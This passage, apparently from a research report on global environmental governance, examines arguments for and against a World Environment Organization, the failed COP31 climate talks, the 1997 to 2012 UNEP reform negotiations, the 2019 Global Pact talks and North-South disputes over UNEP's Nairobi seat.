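| Country A | +6 | −2 | +1 | +5 |
| Country B | −3 | +5 | +1 | +3 |
| Country C | +1 | −4 | +1 | −2 |

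If the countries vote on each rule separately, B blocks the climate rule, A and C block the waste rule, and only the ozone rule passes. The old disputes would then reappear inside the new organization. If A and B were the only countries, they could pass all three rules as a package because both would gain. But with C present, the package fails, and the ozone rule fails too. A and B could pay C to accept the package, since the three countries together gain 6, but they would all have to agree on the payment.

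Konrad von Moltke, an environmental policy scholar, concluded in *The Organization of the Impossible* (2001) that a WEO was "neither possible nor desirable". He based his objection on the many different ways governments organize environmental work at home, and argued that the difficulties multiply at the international level. He thought reformers should ask why some existing treaties work before rearranging them. He supported strengthening UNEP and suggested grouping related treaties into clusters, but dismissed other organizational proposals as a diversion.

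The history of narrower bodies gives some support to his view. Stephan and Zelli (2009), in *International Organizations and the Global Environment*, contrast UNEP, which has a broad mandate, with the World Meteorological Organization, which concentrated on a much narrower field and gained significant authority there.

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar who had run the biodiversity convention's secretariat, also argued in *The Perils of Centralizing Global Environmental Governance* (2000) that advocates of a central authority were relying on an outdated idea of how institutions work and drawing attention away from more urgent problems.

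Adil Najam raised a more basic objection in *The Case Against a New International Environmental Organization* (2003). He argued that the main trouble was governments' unwillingness to make strong commitments and keep them. In his view, merging weak treaties under a new organization with the same members would not strengthen them, and it would let governments appear to act without promising anything more. The history of HFCs partly supports him, since progress came when governments agreed on dates and money, with the institutions unchanged.

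### Biermann's replies

Biermann answered some of these critics directly in his 2001 commentary, *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization*, which appeared in the same first issue of *Global Environmental Politics* as von Moltke's article. His main reply was his two-stage plan. The first stage would leave the regimes in place, so there would be no giant bargaining rounds and no need to fit every treaty into one structure.

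This answers Juma and von Moltke better than it answers Oberthür and Gehring. An upgraded UNEP that leaves the regimes alone looks much like the version Oberthür and Gehring call irrelevant. Biermann thinks it would still help, for example by building environmental expertise in developing countries and giving the environment more political weight. Those are real benefits, but they wouldn't settle a conflict between two treaties. That would have to wait for the second stage, when the objection about bargaining would apply again.

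Biermann also uses the comparison with national governments against von Moltke. Many countries created environment ministries from the 1970s onwards, although the subject's boundaries were no clearer nationally than internationally. Cihon and colleagues agree that unclear boundaries have not stopped governments from setting up such ministries. But the comparison leaves out the authorities above a ministry. When an environment minister and an energy minister disagree, a cabinet or a president can decide between them, and a parliament can change the law. A WEO would have nobody above it to do this unless states gave it the powers that Oberthür and Gehring consider out of reach.

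Najam's objection is harder to answer because no one can observe what governments would have committed to inside a WEO. Advocates can point out that organizations influence governments over time by publishing data and preparing drafts, as UNEP did for several treaties. That is a reason to have an active environmental organization, but it doesn't show that the organization needs control of the treaties. Charnovitz, who supported a WEO, conceded that some of the arguments for it were unconvincing.

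### Regime complexes and kinds of fragmentation

Later researchers moved from debating one organization or many to studying how separate regimes affect each other. Cihon and colleagues define a regime complex as a network of three or more regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership and interactions that may cause problems. For example, the ozone, climate and trade regimes all affect HFCs, and most countries belong to all three.

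Governments in a regime complex can take a proposal to whichever forum suits them, a practice called forum shopping. This can weaken rules if a country moves an issue to a body with looser requirements. Cihon and colleagues note that forum shopping can also be useful. For example, the island states moved the issue of HFCs from the climate talks, where developing countries had no binding limits, to a treaty that had both limits and a fund. If a single organization had held all responsibility for the atmosphere, they might have had no other forum to take it to.

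Biermann himself helped refine the idea in *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures* (2009), written with three colleagues. The paper distinguishes synergistic, cooperative and conflictive fragmentation by how closely institutions are connected, whether their basic norms agree and which countries support them.

| | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between institutions | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | One core institution, with looser ties to the others | Several institutions with few or no ties |
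| Basic norms | Integrated | Compatible | In conflict |
| Important countries | Support the same institutions | Some stay outside the core but still cooperate | Support different institutions |
| Example | The ozone treaties | The climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol | Biodiversity and trade rules on plant genetic resources |

The United States illustrates the middle column because it joined the climate convention but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. The four researchers consider synergistic fragmentation a realistic second-best option where a single universal arrangement is unattainable. They expect conflictive fragmentation to do more harm than good, and think cooperative fragmentation has both higher costs and possible benefits.

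This case for reform is more modest than the case for a full merger, and more useful because it separates harmless division from damaging division. The labels depend, though, on where one draws the boundary around a subject. The ozone treaties look synergistic on their own, but before 2016 they encouraged the use of a gas that the Kyoto Protocol restricted. The Kigali Amendment brought the two sets of rules into line without merging the institutions.

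### The collapse of COP31

The November 2026 climate COP in Antalya, Turkey, is a recent test of how much structure matters. Turkey hosted the meeting, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. Besides many technical decisions, the two presidencies wanted an overarching political statement, known as a cover decision. This statement, called the Antalya Pact, consisted of a two-page text for the climate convention and a longer one for the Paris Agreement.

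The main dispute was over whether the text should mention a move away from fossil fuels, which the European Union wanted and Saudi Arabia opposed. Bowen proposed a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, and it failed even after a late change added a veiled reference, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). The draft also promoted carbon capture, which critics say lets the fossil fuel industry carry on. Bowen said he had met "unbridgeable red lines". The Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported that the meeting ended on Sunday 22 November, two days late, and that neither text passed.

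Fragmentation between treaties did not cause this failure, because the governments were all arguing about one subject in one forum with one secretariat. If the climate convention had been inside a WEO, the same delegates would still have been negotiating with each other. Several of their disputes also involved energy, trade and finance, which a WEO would not have controlled.

The meeting did produce results on narrower subjects. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) described them as fairly limited, but parties agreed on support for countries hit by climate disasters, among other things. Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, also listed decisions on national adaptation plans and technology. This fits Oberthür and Gehring's preference for bargaining issue by issue, since the package failed while many separate decisions were agreed. However, Chatterjee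 and Kung reported that separate talks on cutting emissions and on the content of national climate plans also ended without agreement.

Consensus is a more plausible cause, because a single objection can stop a decision. National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making* listed the EU's members, the United Kingdom, Norway, Panama, Belize, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands among the countries that formally objected. Those named total 33 of nearly 200 countries. If most of the others had voted for the pact, it would have easily won a simple majority and probably three quarters of the vote.

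Panama had demanded such a change in a letter quoted in *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026). It called for simple-majority decisions when consensus fails, and threatened to object to any outcome that did not reform the rules. Under the rule Panama proposed, the other countries could probably have adopted the text that Panama rejected.

Voting would also have changed the draft, because Bowen would have needed a majority instead of everyone's consent. It is unclear whether a majority wanted a fossil fuel roadmap. According to Chatterjee and Kung's unnamed sources, the EU claimed that 130 countries supported one, while groups with more than 100 developing countries did not. The two figures cannot both be right, because they add up to more than the number of parties. With 130 votes, the roadmap would have had a simple majority but not a three-quarters majority. If more than 100 countries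 had voted against it, the roadmap would have failed under either rule.

The EU defended its refusal by rejecting the idea that consensus justified a weak result, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for the collapse because many developing countries were willing to accept the pact despite its faults. The two accounts differ on who was unreasonable, but in both the problem was a conflict of interests, and the consensus rule let each side block the other.

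The consensus rule is difficult to change. Bowen complained that it takes consensus to change consensus, which is true of the simplest route, adopting the climate COP's rules of procedure. These are still a draft because of the dispute over voting. The convention also allows three quarters of the parties present and voting to adopt an amendment once efforts at consensus have failed, but governments would then have to ratify it. Papua New Guinea and Mexico had proposed an amendment on voting, but *The COP we need* (Goodfellow 2026) reports that the COP put it on hold on the first day in Antalya. Stiell's reforms, announced on 3 December, kept the consensus rule, though he promised to support further changes that the parties agreed on.

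Majority voting would have its own limits. Indu Murthy, an Indian climate researcher quoted in the National Herald, warned that a vote cannot force a country to cut its emissions and that countries on the losing side might leave. The WTO's experience also suggests that a central organization doesn't remove the problem. Its founding agreement permits votes, but its members have kept to consensus, and the broad round of trade talks they began in 2001 never produced the planned overall deal.

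Governments that cannot persuade everyone sometimes look for a smaller group. Hindustan Times' *‘COP-llapse’ in Turkey* reported that, after COP31, some observers expected more agreements outside the climate COPs, such as the Santa Marta initiative among countries that want to phase out fossil fuels. Cihon and colleagues cite an earlier example, a US-led partnership in Asia and the Pacific that obtained non-binding promises from countries without Kyoto commitments. Some researchers think it helped climate policy by bypassing a deadlock. Such groups add to fragmentation, and governments would have the same reason to form them under a WEO that decided by consensus.

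## The negotiations of 1997 to 2012 and their outcome

Governments also worked mostly by consensus when they discussed a WEO itself. They returned to the question repeatedly between 1997 and 2012 without producing a founding treaty. Instead, they made a series of smaller changes to UNEP, the last of which created the UN Environment Assembly (UNEA).

### Four leaders and a task force, 1997 to 1999

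UNEP's own governing body moved first, adopting the Nairobi Declaration in February 1997, which called UNEP "the leading global environmental authority". Few governments backed this up with money. *Mapping the Future of International Environmental Governance*, a history of these talks by the Indian international lawyer Bharat Desai, shows that payments to UNEP's Environment Fund fell from $124 million in 1994–95 to $85.6 million in 2000–01. The number of countries paying into it dropped from 88 in 1997 to 56 in 2000.

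In June 1997 the leaders of Germany, Brazil, Singapore and South Africa took their proposal for an umbrella organization to a special session of the UN General Assembly, called to review progress since the 1992 Rio summit. *Global Initiative on Sustainable Development* (Kohl, Cardoso and colleagues, 1997) was a joint declaration rather than a draft resolution, so the Assembly did not have to vote on it. It also covered other subjects, including forests, urbanization, transport and climate change, according to the Japan Times' *Four nations urge U.N. to work on environment* (1997).

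The proposal also came late. Delegates had been negotiating the session's main document since February, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1997), a service that reports on UN environmental talks. The session did not decide to create the organization, and Desai calls the whole event a dismal failure.

Early in 1998 the UN Secretary-General appointed a 21-member task force under Klaus Töpfer, UNEP's new director and a former German environment minister. The task force reported in June that the UN's environmental work suffered from "substantial overlaps, unrecognized linkages and gaps", and called these flaws basic and pervasive. The General Assembly responded in July 1999 with resolution 53/242, which provided for two new bodies: the Environment Management Group (EMG), the committee of UN bodies that UNEP chairs, and the Global Ministerial Environment Forum, where environment ministers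 could discuss policy.

The forum was UNEP's existing Governing Council meeting at ministerial level, and the resolution did not set up a separate organ. Ministers from any country could take part, but the Council still had only 58 members. Neither arrangement took authority away from a treaty, an agency or a government, which probably explains why governments could agree on both within about a year of the task force's report.

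### Cartagena, 2002

The next round began inside UNEP in February 2001, when the Governing Council set up a group of ministers, open to every government, to assess the system's weaknesses and propose remedies. European governments were the most likely sponsors of a WEO, but they had been cautious so far. *Whither MEAs?*, a paper on trade and environmental treaties, reports that EU environment ministers passed a resolution in October 2000 that recognized the complexity of the issues but did not call for a WEO.

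The group met six times between April 2001 and February 2002, in New York (twice), Bonn, Algiers, Montreal and Cartagena, Colombia. It had four main options:

- give the UN Trusteeship Council, which once supervised colonial territories, a new mandate for the environment and the global commons
- create a new WEO
- turn UNEP into a specialized agency
- keep UNEP as it was, with more secure funding.

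The ministers had agreed to avoid creating new institutions as far as possible, so the choice was tilted against a new organization from the start. At the last meeting, the European Community wanted to build on UNEP and eventually establish a WEO. The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, and China were willing to strengthen UNEP only within its existing mandate, and insisted that any proposal on treaties respect the autonomy of the COPs. They also opposed making UNEP a specialized agency, as did the United States and Russia.

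Most of the world's governments opposed the two larger options, so the ministers settled for the fourth, with some additions. The Cartagena outcome of 15 February 2002 kept the ministerial forum, called for better coordination through the EMG, and supported closer links between related treaties. It also led to the suggested scale of contributions that later failed to fill the Environment Fund.

Universal membership of the Governing Council was too contentious to settle. Later in 2002, the Johannesburg summit called it an "important but complex issue" and passed it to the General Assembly, which asked governments to send written comments by October 2003. They took another nine years to agree, even though universal membership was the most modest institutional change proposed, since every treaty would have kept its independence.

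### Paris and New York, 2005 to 2009

The 2005 UN summit reopened the subject by asking the General Assembly to explore a more coherent framework for environmental work. Enrique Berruga and Peter Maurer, the Mexican and Swiss ambassadors to the UN, chaired the consultations. In *Talking points IEG* (2007), they described their mandate as a vaguely worded political compromise and urged delegations to treat the vagueness as room to be inventive.

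Meanwhile, a UN panel on reform recommended in 2006 that governments upgrade UNEP. The panel considered UNEP "weak, under-funded and ineffective in its core functions", according to *The promise of new institutionalism*, Marjanneke Vijge's 2013 study of why no world environment organization emerged.

In February 2007, President Chirac tried a different forum by inviting governments to a conference in Paris. Governments could choose whether to endorse the resulting Paris Call for Action, so the text could be ambitious because reluctant states could not weaken it. But the call was not binding, and several of the largest economies did not join. The General Assembly's president, Haya Rashed Al Khalifa, told the conference that the Assembly was the ideal place for concerted action.

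France then formed a Group of Friends of the UNEO to win over more countries. The French government counted 52 members, but Vijge puts the number at about 25 and says the group was never very cohesive. It became inactive when Chirac left office that May. France had committed no money or staff to the organization it was promoting, and one of Vijge's interviewees suspected the campaign was a cost-free way to look good on the environment.

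Berruga and Maurer found delegations in New York divided between "incrementalists", who wanted to improve existing bodies, and "transformers", who wanted a new framework. The transformers disagreed about whether this should be a UNEO, a more developed network of institutions, or a legal "roof" over all the UN's environmental bodies and the global treaties. The incrementalists had a longer and more concrete list, which included steadier funding, common services for treaties, COPs held back to back, and shared scientific work.

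Governments had already had trouble carrying out the decisions they made at Cartagena, so the chairs asked both camps why a new institution would change that. They also asked delegations to say what they wanted to achieve before choosing a structure. Some governments saw fragmentation as a harmless division of labour among specialists, while others saw it as the source of the inefficiency.

The General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but the chairs wanted a text that everyone could accept. A draft circulated in 2008 and was revised again in January 2009. In February the ambassadors leading the talks stopped them because progress was slow, and asked the environment ministers in Nairobi to take over. Vijge notes that the move had a political advantage, since quarrels over development and security are more prominent in New York.

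### From Nairobi to Rio, 2009 to 2012

The ministers' forum appointed a consultative group, whose work became known as the Belgrade process. In February 2010 the group presented options, some small and some broad. A successor group narrowed the broad options to those with the most support from governments, and presented them a year later as the Nairobi-Helsinki outcome. These still included turning UNEP into a UNEO.

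The environment ministers could not make the choice themselves, because only the General Assembly could change UNEP's status within the UN and they could not commit their governments' finance or foreign ministries. The options therefore went to the Rio+20 conference of June 2012, where presidents and prime ministers took part and some delegations argued strongly for a UNEO.

The Rio+20 declaration, *The future we want*, used the word "upgrade" but did not adopt the proposal for a UNEO. In the 2000s the European Union had used the word to mean turning UNEP into an agency. In paragraph 88 of the declaration, it meant eight measures that would leave UNEP a programme, including universal membership of the Governing Council and more money. Leaders invited the General Assembly to adopt the measures by resolution at its next session, according to the text in InforMEA.

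The bargaining was nearly over when a draft containing both central decisions came before the UN General Assembly (2012). These were to upgrade UNEP as paragraph 88 set out and to open its Governing Council to every member state. Their wording barely changed in resolution 67/213, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Governing Council of the United Nations Environment Programme* (2012), which governments adopted without a vote on 21 December 2012.

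### What changed in 2012 and 2013

The enlarged Council met for the first time in February 2013. The next month the General Assembly renamed it the UN Environment Assembly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the governing body | 58 states, elected by the General Assembly | All 193 UN member states |
| Name | Governing Council | UN Environment Assembly |
| Meetings of ministers | Global Ministerial Environment Forum | A ministerial segment within UNEA |
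| UN regular budget | Paid for the core staff and Council meetings | A promise of more money |
| Other funding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Legal status | Subsidiary body of the General Assembly, with no founding treaty | The same |
| Authority over COPs | None | None |

The promise of money was loosely worded. IISD (2012) reported that the resolution recalled the decision to provide "secure, stable, adequate and increased financial resources" from the regular budget and voluntary contributions. A government could support that without agreeing to pay any particular amount. The regular budget's contribution grew afterwards but remained a very small part of UNEP's income.

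According to IISD, the resolution renaming UNEP's governing body stated that it did not change the body's function or UNEP's mandate. Indonesia still objected to the timing and to "picking and choosing" elements for adoption, and another delegation insisted that the decision must not set a precedent.

UNEA held its first session in Nairobi from 23 to 27 June 2014. *The Advent of the United Nations Environment Assembly* (Desai, 2015) reports that 170 national delegations and 80 ministers attended. The high attendance gave the meeting more political weight but left less time for each government. UNEP's *Proceedings of the United Nations Environment Assembly* (2014) records a limit of five minutes for each government's statement, so one full-length statement from each of the 170 delegations would have taken more than 14 hours in total. Desai complained that the format limited ministers to brief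 formal statements and left no room for issues that needed long discussion.

UNEP described resolution 67/213 as a landmark. Desai called universal membership a watershed but wondered whether UNEA was old wine in a new bottle, since it was a subsidiary organ of a body that was itself a subsidiary organ. UNEA has to report its decisions to the General Assembly, whereas a specialized agency's assembly does not. UNEA also gained no control over the COPs, since the General Assembly had no power to grant such control.

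Desai hoped that UNEA would help turn UNEP into an agency. In his account of the Cartagena talks, he had predicted that universal membership and secure funding would leave UNEP one step away from becoming one. UNEP gained universal membership but only part of the secure funding, and more than a decade later governments have not made it an agency.

### The Global Pact talks, 2018 and 2019

France next tried to unify environmental law rather than its institutions. In 2015 the Club des juristes, a group of French lawyers, proposed a binding treaty that would gather the general principles of environmental law into one "umbrella text". These principles are scattered across treaties and declarations such as the 1992 Rio Declaration. Each existing treaty would keep its COP and secretariat, but governments would apply a common set of rights and duties across all of them. Supporters took the UN's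 human rights treaties as a model.

Laurent Fabius, who had presided over the Paris climate conference, took up the idea, and experts from about 40 countries helped produce a draft in three months. President Emmanuel Macron promised to take it to the UN. On 10 May 2018 the General Assembly voted by 143 to 5, with 7 abstentions, to set up a working group to examine gaps in environmental law and whether a new instrument was needed. Almost three-quarters of the UN's members voted in favour.

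That majority was of little use once the working group met, because the group worked by consensus. It held three sessions in Nairobi between January and May 2019. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *3rd Substantive Session of the Ad Hoc Open Ended Working Group* (2019) describes how the text was narrowed. In April the chairs, from Lebanon and Portugal, circulated elements that included an international conference to adopt an instrument, a preparatory committee and a timetable. In May, Argentina, Mexico, Brazil, the United States, Russia and Japan were among the countries that noted a lack of consensus on anything legally binding, and proposals for a binding text were dropped within about a day.

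The United States objected that governments had not agreed on what the problem was. Bangladesh, which had co-sponsored the 2018 resolution, said the existing principles reflected a delicate balance reached through long negotiations. Malaysia opposed any instrument covering the existing treaties. Argentina regarded environmental law as inherently fragmented because states had built it piece by piece without a hierarchy, and it wanted them to carry out the treaties they had. Many developing countries thought a lack of money and technology mattered more than any missing principle. Micronesia was one of the few countries to defend the pact as a remedy for fragmentation.

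The recommendations the group adopted in the early hours of 23 May did not mention a global pact. They invited the COPs to cooperate more while "preserving their independence", and asked UNEA to prepare a political declaration for UNEP's fiftieth anniversary in 2022. They also reaffirmed UNEP as the leading global environmental authority, in almost the same words as the Nairobi Declaration of 1997. One of the chairs, Francisco Duarte Lopes, acknowledged that the outcome was weak, but said it rested on consensus and was a first step.

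The French had also made enemies by how they pursued the pact. Observers told the Bulletin that its champions had "skipped the line" by going straight to the General Assembly without first building support among the governments and bodies that usually negotiate environmental law. A majority vote got them a negotiation quickly, but it did not win over the states that had disliked the idea from the start, and they used the consensus rule to scale it back.

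### Vijge's explanation

In a 2013 article, Vijge drew on published work and 22 interviews with scholars and practitioners to explain why decades of proposals had not led to a world environment organization. Vijge combined three theories of how institutions persist and concluded that they complement each other. The later Global Pact talks offer a further check on this explanation.

Path dependency, in which past choices make some later choices easier than others, is part of the explanation. Each time governments found the system poorly coordinated, they added a small body to coordinate it, which made the system more complicated and a large reorganization harder. The General Assembly's response to the Töpfer report is a good example. Path dependency explains the changes of 2012 and 2013 less well, because governments also ended the ministerial forum after twelve years, replaced the Governing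 Council, and used Rio+20 to replace the UN Commission on Sustainable Development with a new political forum. Governments could evidently dismantle institutions when no one's authority was at stake.

Self-interest explains more of the record. On this view, governments accept a reform only when they expect to gain from it, and many prefer a weak UNEP because a strong one might constrain them. Other UN agencies and treaty secretariats also resist, for fear of losing staff, budgets and autonomy. This explains why universal membership succeeded and the proposal for an agency did not. Universal membership gave 135 more states a seat and took away only some of the existing members' influence. An agency would have brought compulsory dues and perhaps new obligations, and even France did not offer to pay for it.

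The drawback of this theory is that it can fit almost any result. A weak system might be what governments want, or it might be a bad outcome that each helped cause by pursuing its own interests. Vijge acknowledges that the theory offers no way to tell which is true.

The article also argues that the people in these talks had learned a routine. It counts about forty proposals and calls for an environmental organization. At successive meetings, participants repeated similar diagnoses, argued about institutions before agreeing on the problem, and settled on something small so that governments would not seem idle. The later record supports this. In 2019 the United States complained that nobody had defined the problem, which is close to what Berruga and Maurer had told delegations twelve years earlier. But habit does not explain why ten years of repetitive talks ended with universal membership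 and not an agency, when the same people had been discussing both.

Vijge identified the limited membership of UNEP's Governing Council as one obstacle to reform. Much of the debate took place there, and the Council could not decide on reform partly because it had only 58 members. Every government has had a seat in UNEA since 2013, but UNEP's legal status has not changed. The limited membership may have slowed the talks, but it did not keep UNEP from becoming an agency.

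Vijge gives more weight to opposition from powerful states, including the United States and China, and to distrust between richer and poorer countries. Those states could block a consensus at the UN, but they had no legal veto over a new organization. The 46 governments behind the Paris Call could have negotiated and ratified a founding treaty among themselves and invited others to join later. There is no evidence from any of the rounds that they tried. The interviews Vijge cites, which date from 2009, do not fully explain why, but the practical difficulties are clear. The new organization would have lacked dues from several of the largest economies, UNEP would have continued alongside it, and the COPs would have had no obligations to it. The supporters apparently preferred to keep UNEP, a weaker body that included every state, than to create a new organization without the largest ones.

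## Why developing and industrialized countries disagreed

Richer and poorer countries disagreed about environmental institutions before UNEP existed. Sweden proposed the 1972 Stockholm conference out of concern about pollution. Developing countries thought this focus was too narrow and feared it would hold back their industries. Donald Kaniaru, who was a member of Kenya's delegation at the UN and later worked for UNEP for three decades, recounts in *The Stockholm Conference and the Birth of the United Nations Environment Programme* that these countries also wanted assurances of extra money and technical help before they would attend.

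The conference agenda grew to include poverty and development. On the day it created UNEP, the General Assembly recommended that funds for environmental programmes come on top of planned aid to developing countries (text on the same page as the UN General Assembly's *International prize for the most outstanding contribution in the field* (1972)). The recommendation did not oblige any donor to give a particular sum.

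Some critics think the two sides agreed more than they admitted. According to a book review from H-Diplo, a forum for historians of diplomacy, these critics believe that governments in both North and South put economic growth first and deliberately made UNEP weak. Even if the critics are right, North and South had different reasons for wanting a weak body.

### What developing countries stood to lose

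Developing countries' first worry was that a new organization could slow their economic growth. A limit on emissions or chemicals can be expensive for a country that has yet to build most of its power stations and factories. UNEP cannot impose such limits, but some of the proposed organizations could have done so by majority vote.

The second reason was trade. Several designs for a WEO would have linked environmental promises to trade, and a link offered as a reward could easily become a condition for exporters to sell abroad. Developing countries still raise this concern. At the seventh session of UNEP's assembly (UNEA-7) in December 2025, Brazil, speaking for the BRICS group (named for Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), rejected unilateral measures that restrict trade, according to IISD's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

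Developing countries wanted technology as well as money. At UNEA-7, several industrialized countries wanted wildfire-prevention technology to be transferred between countries on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms", which let a patent owner refuse or set a price. The African Group objected that "mutually agreed terms" weakened commitments that governments had already made under other treaties.

These demands rest on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which governments wrote into the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, all states share a duty to protect the environment, but industrialized countries should do more because they have caused more of the damage and have more money and technology.

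Each treaty has its own lists of countries for applying the principle, as in the Kyoto Protocol, the Basel amendment on waste exports and the Kigali Amendment. A full merger would give governments a chance to replace these with a single list. China, which is far richer than it was in the 1990s, could lose from this change, while a very poor country might gain if the new list reserved help for those that needed it most.

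Governments had a version of this argument at UNEA-7. Some proposed directing help to "countries with capacity constraints" instead of developing countries, and developing countries strongly opposed the new category. In a resolution on the seaweed piling up on Caribbean and West African beaches, delegates settled on "affected developing countries". The African Group still complained at the end of the session that the texts lacked references to differentiated responsibilities and finance.

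### How Nairobi became UNEP's seat

The Stockholm conference did not decide where to put UNEP's secretariat. Thirteen cities became candidates, including New York, Geneva, Vienna, London, Mexico City, New Delhi and Nairobi.

Kenya had learned from an earlier defeat. In 1965 it had bid to host the new UN Industrial Development Organization, and in a secret ballot Nairobi beat Paris but lost to Vienna. Secret ballots make it easy to break a promise of support, so in 1972 the Kenyan delegation insisted that governments first vote on whether to hold a secret ballot, and the governments decided against it.

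Before Kenya asked for Nairobi, African governments agreed on a draft that said only that the secretariat should be in a developing country. India and Mexico could support this without giving up their own bids, and their neighbours in Asia and Latin America could support it too.

Western governments replied that the UN had cost estimates only for its established headquarters cities. They also argued that a small coordinating body belonged near the agencies it coordinated and that a remote city would be expensive. Some wanted to wait until 1973. Kaniaru answers that by this reasoning no UN body would ever be based in a developing country.

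*Inside the diplomatic moves that brought UNEP to Nairobi* (Osen, 2021), a newspaper account based on Stanley Johnson's history of UNEP, describes how Nairobi won the contest to host the organization. Kenya's ambassador, Joseph Odero-Jowi, circulated a 17-page description of the city that covered its climate, its airport and the 55 countries with missions there. The UN sent two officials to check, and they reported favourably. Mexico City had already dropped out. India withdrew after its prime minister, Indira Gandhi, and Kenya's president, Jomo Kenyatta, settled the matter between them.

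Before the vote, a US ambassador warned that Kenya's "polarizing" tactics would make it harder for the United States to accept its commitments. Odero-Jowi answered that confrontation was unavoidable "when efforts are made to frustrate the will of the majority", Osen reports.

On 15 December 1972 the General Assembly chose Nairobi as the site of its environment secretariat by 128 votes to none, with four members not voting (UN General Assembly, *Location of the environment secretariat*, 1972). Earlier opponents of Nairobi did not vote against it, probably because the outcome was certain by then. The resolution's general reason for the choice was that the UN and its specialized agencies all had their headquarters in North America and Western Europe, and governments wanted a fairer distribution. Supporters of Nairobi can use the same argument about any new environmental body.

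### Why the seat matters in every reform

A WEO would need a headquarters, and no choice of city would be neutral. UNON, the UN's office in Nairobi, describes itself as the only UN headquarters in the global South. UNEP quotes Rachelle Omamo, then Kenya's foreign minister, calling the programme a way for people in the South to voice their environmental concerns. Putting a new organization in Geneva would look like a reversal of the 1972 decision to base UNEP in Nairobi, even if the new body did more for the environment than UNEP does.

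Kenya also has a more direct interest. In an undated policy brief, Ivanova counts 75 foreign missions and 23 international organizations in Nairobi. She argues that the UN's presence has strengthened Kenya politically and helped make it the region's largest humanitarian hub.

Other developing countries gain less from the location, and for some it is a burden. Many have no mission in Nairobi. In her brief, Ivanova puts the share of UN members with missions there at about 40 per cent, somewhat lower than the UN inspectors found. She also says that poor air connections within Africa and restrictive immigration rules make it hard to attend meetings.

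Suppose a small country has two diplomats in Geneva who cover hazardous waste, wildlife trade, health and the WTO. If the waste and wildlife secretariats moved to Nairobi, the country would have to fly someone there regularly or open another mission. The same move would help a neighbour that has an embassy in Nairobi and nobody in Geneva. The two governments could take opposite positions on the move and both say they were defending the South.

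### The case for consolidation from the South

A single organization could also make it easier for poor countries to be represented. A poor country might afford one mission at the organization's seat but can't keep specialists in Bonn, Montreal and Geneva, where the climate, biodiversity and chemicals secretariats are. In the Down To Earth article *UN Environmental Assembly drops resolution on strengthening UNEP Nairobi headquarters*, Ken Mwathe of the conservation group BirdLife International said that grouping the treaty secretariats in Nairobi would save money, cut travel emissions and make administration easier to coordinate.

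Developing countries also outnumber industrialized ones. In 1972 they used their majority to win the headquarters, and they could use it in the same way to shape the agenda and budget of an organization that took decisions by vote. Donors earmark much of the money in the present system for projects they like. During the preparatory talks for UNEA-7, Russia proposed a general fund to pay for every decision of the assembly, not only those "favored by developed countries". Governments did not take up the proposal, but recipients often make the same complaint, and a single organization could in principle give them a vote on how to divide the money.

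Refusing a World Environment Organization (WEO) does not protect countries from environmental trade measures, since the European Union introduced its carbon charge on imports without one. If a WEO managed the finance for all the environmental treaties, it would be easier to check whether a donor was counting the same grant towards several promises.

This is a good case, but it depends on where the organization sits, how it votes and who controls its money. The UNEO would have delivered little of it, because the COPs and the promises on finance and technology would have stayed separate. Oran Young, a scholar of international institutions whom Hanschel (2013) quotes, similarly says that reorganizing UNEP cannot replace changes to the underlying rights and rules.

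### Divisions within North and South

Neither group has been united, and some governments have changed position. The motives in the last column below are inferences, since governments seldom announce such motives.

| Country | What it has done | Probable interest |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Won UNEP's seat in 1972; asked in 2025 that talks on strengthening Nairobi continue | Jobs, foreign missions and diplomatic influence |
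| Brazil | Co-sponsored the 1997 proposal; did not join the Paris Call in 2007 | A larger voice for the South without outside control over its forests |
| India | Did not join the Paris Call; at first resisted controls on HFCs under the Montreal Protocol | Time and money for industrial growth |
| Saudi Arabia | Stressed the independence of each treaty in 2025 | Keeping climate policy in a forum where one objection can stop a decision |
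| Germany | Co-sponsored the 1997 proposal | Similar rules for foreign competitors of its own regulated industries |
| France | Led the campaign for a UNEO | Diplomatic credit at little cost |
| United States | Opposed an agency in 2002; rejected every UNEA-7 text | Avoiding dues and new obligations |
| Japan | Resisted a binding text in 2019; co-sponsored a UNEA-7 resolution on cooperation among treaties | Savings without new powers |
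| Russia | Opposed an agency in 2002; asked for a general fund in 2025 | Less influence for Western donors |

African governments come closest to a common position, at least in favoring Nairobi as a host city. Their environment ministers backed it as the seat of a new scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and Kenya asked other governments at UNEA-7 to do the same. But at Cartagena in 2002, the Group of 77, which includes African countries, had opposed turning UNEP into a specialized agency. An agency based in Nairobi would have suited Kenya well, but its appeal is much less obvious for a country with no embassy there, no guarantee of extra funds and many treaty obligations.

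The industrialized countries disagreed mainly over whether they wanted a stronger organization at all. Most European governments already had strict environmental laws, so a WEO might have required little change from them while putting pressure on others to catch up. The United States, Russia and Japan had less to gain from that and more reason to worry about being outvoted. Japan's 2025 resolution, co-sponsored by Panama, shows what this group could accept. It encourages governments to carry out related treaties together and calls for better tools from UNEP for preparing national reports. Even so, several delegations urged caution because the treaties have different members and governing bodies.

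### The dropped resolution of December 2025

Mexico, which had competed with Nairobi in 1972 to host UNEP, proposed the UNEA-7 resolution on strengthening UNEP's headquarters. Down To Earth reported that under the draft, governments would have considered Nairobi for the secretariats and meetings of future treaties. Delegates also debated a passage on moving existing secretariats to the city, which critics said would be extremely expensive and would lose expertise.

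One delegation rejected the idea of making Nairobi the centre of environmental decision-making, and others wanted UNEP to streamline its own procedures before it took on a larger role. Another dispute concerned Kenya, which criminalizes LGBTQ+ people. Some delegations wanted the text to extend UN privileges and immunities to the spouses and dependants of UN staff, and said this should protect LGBTQI+ people.

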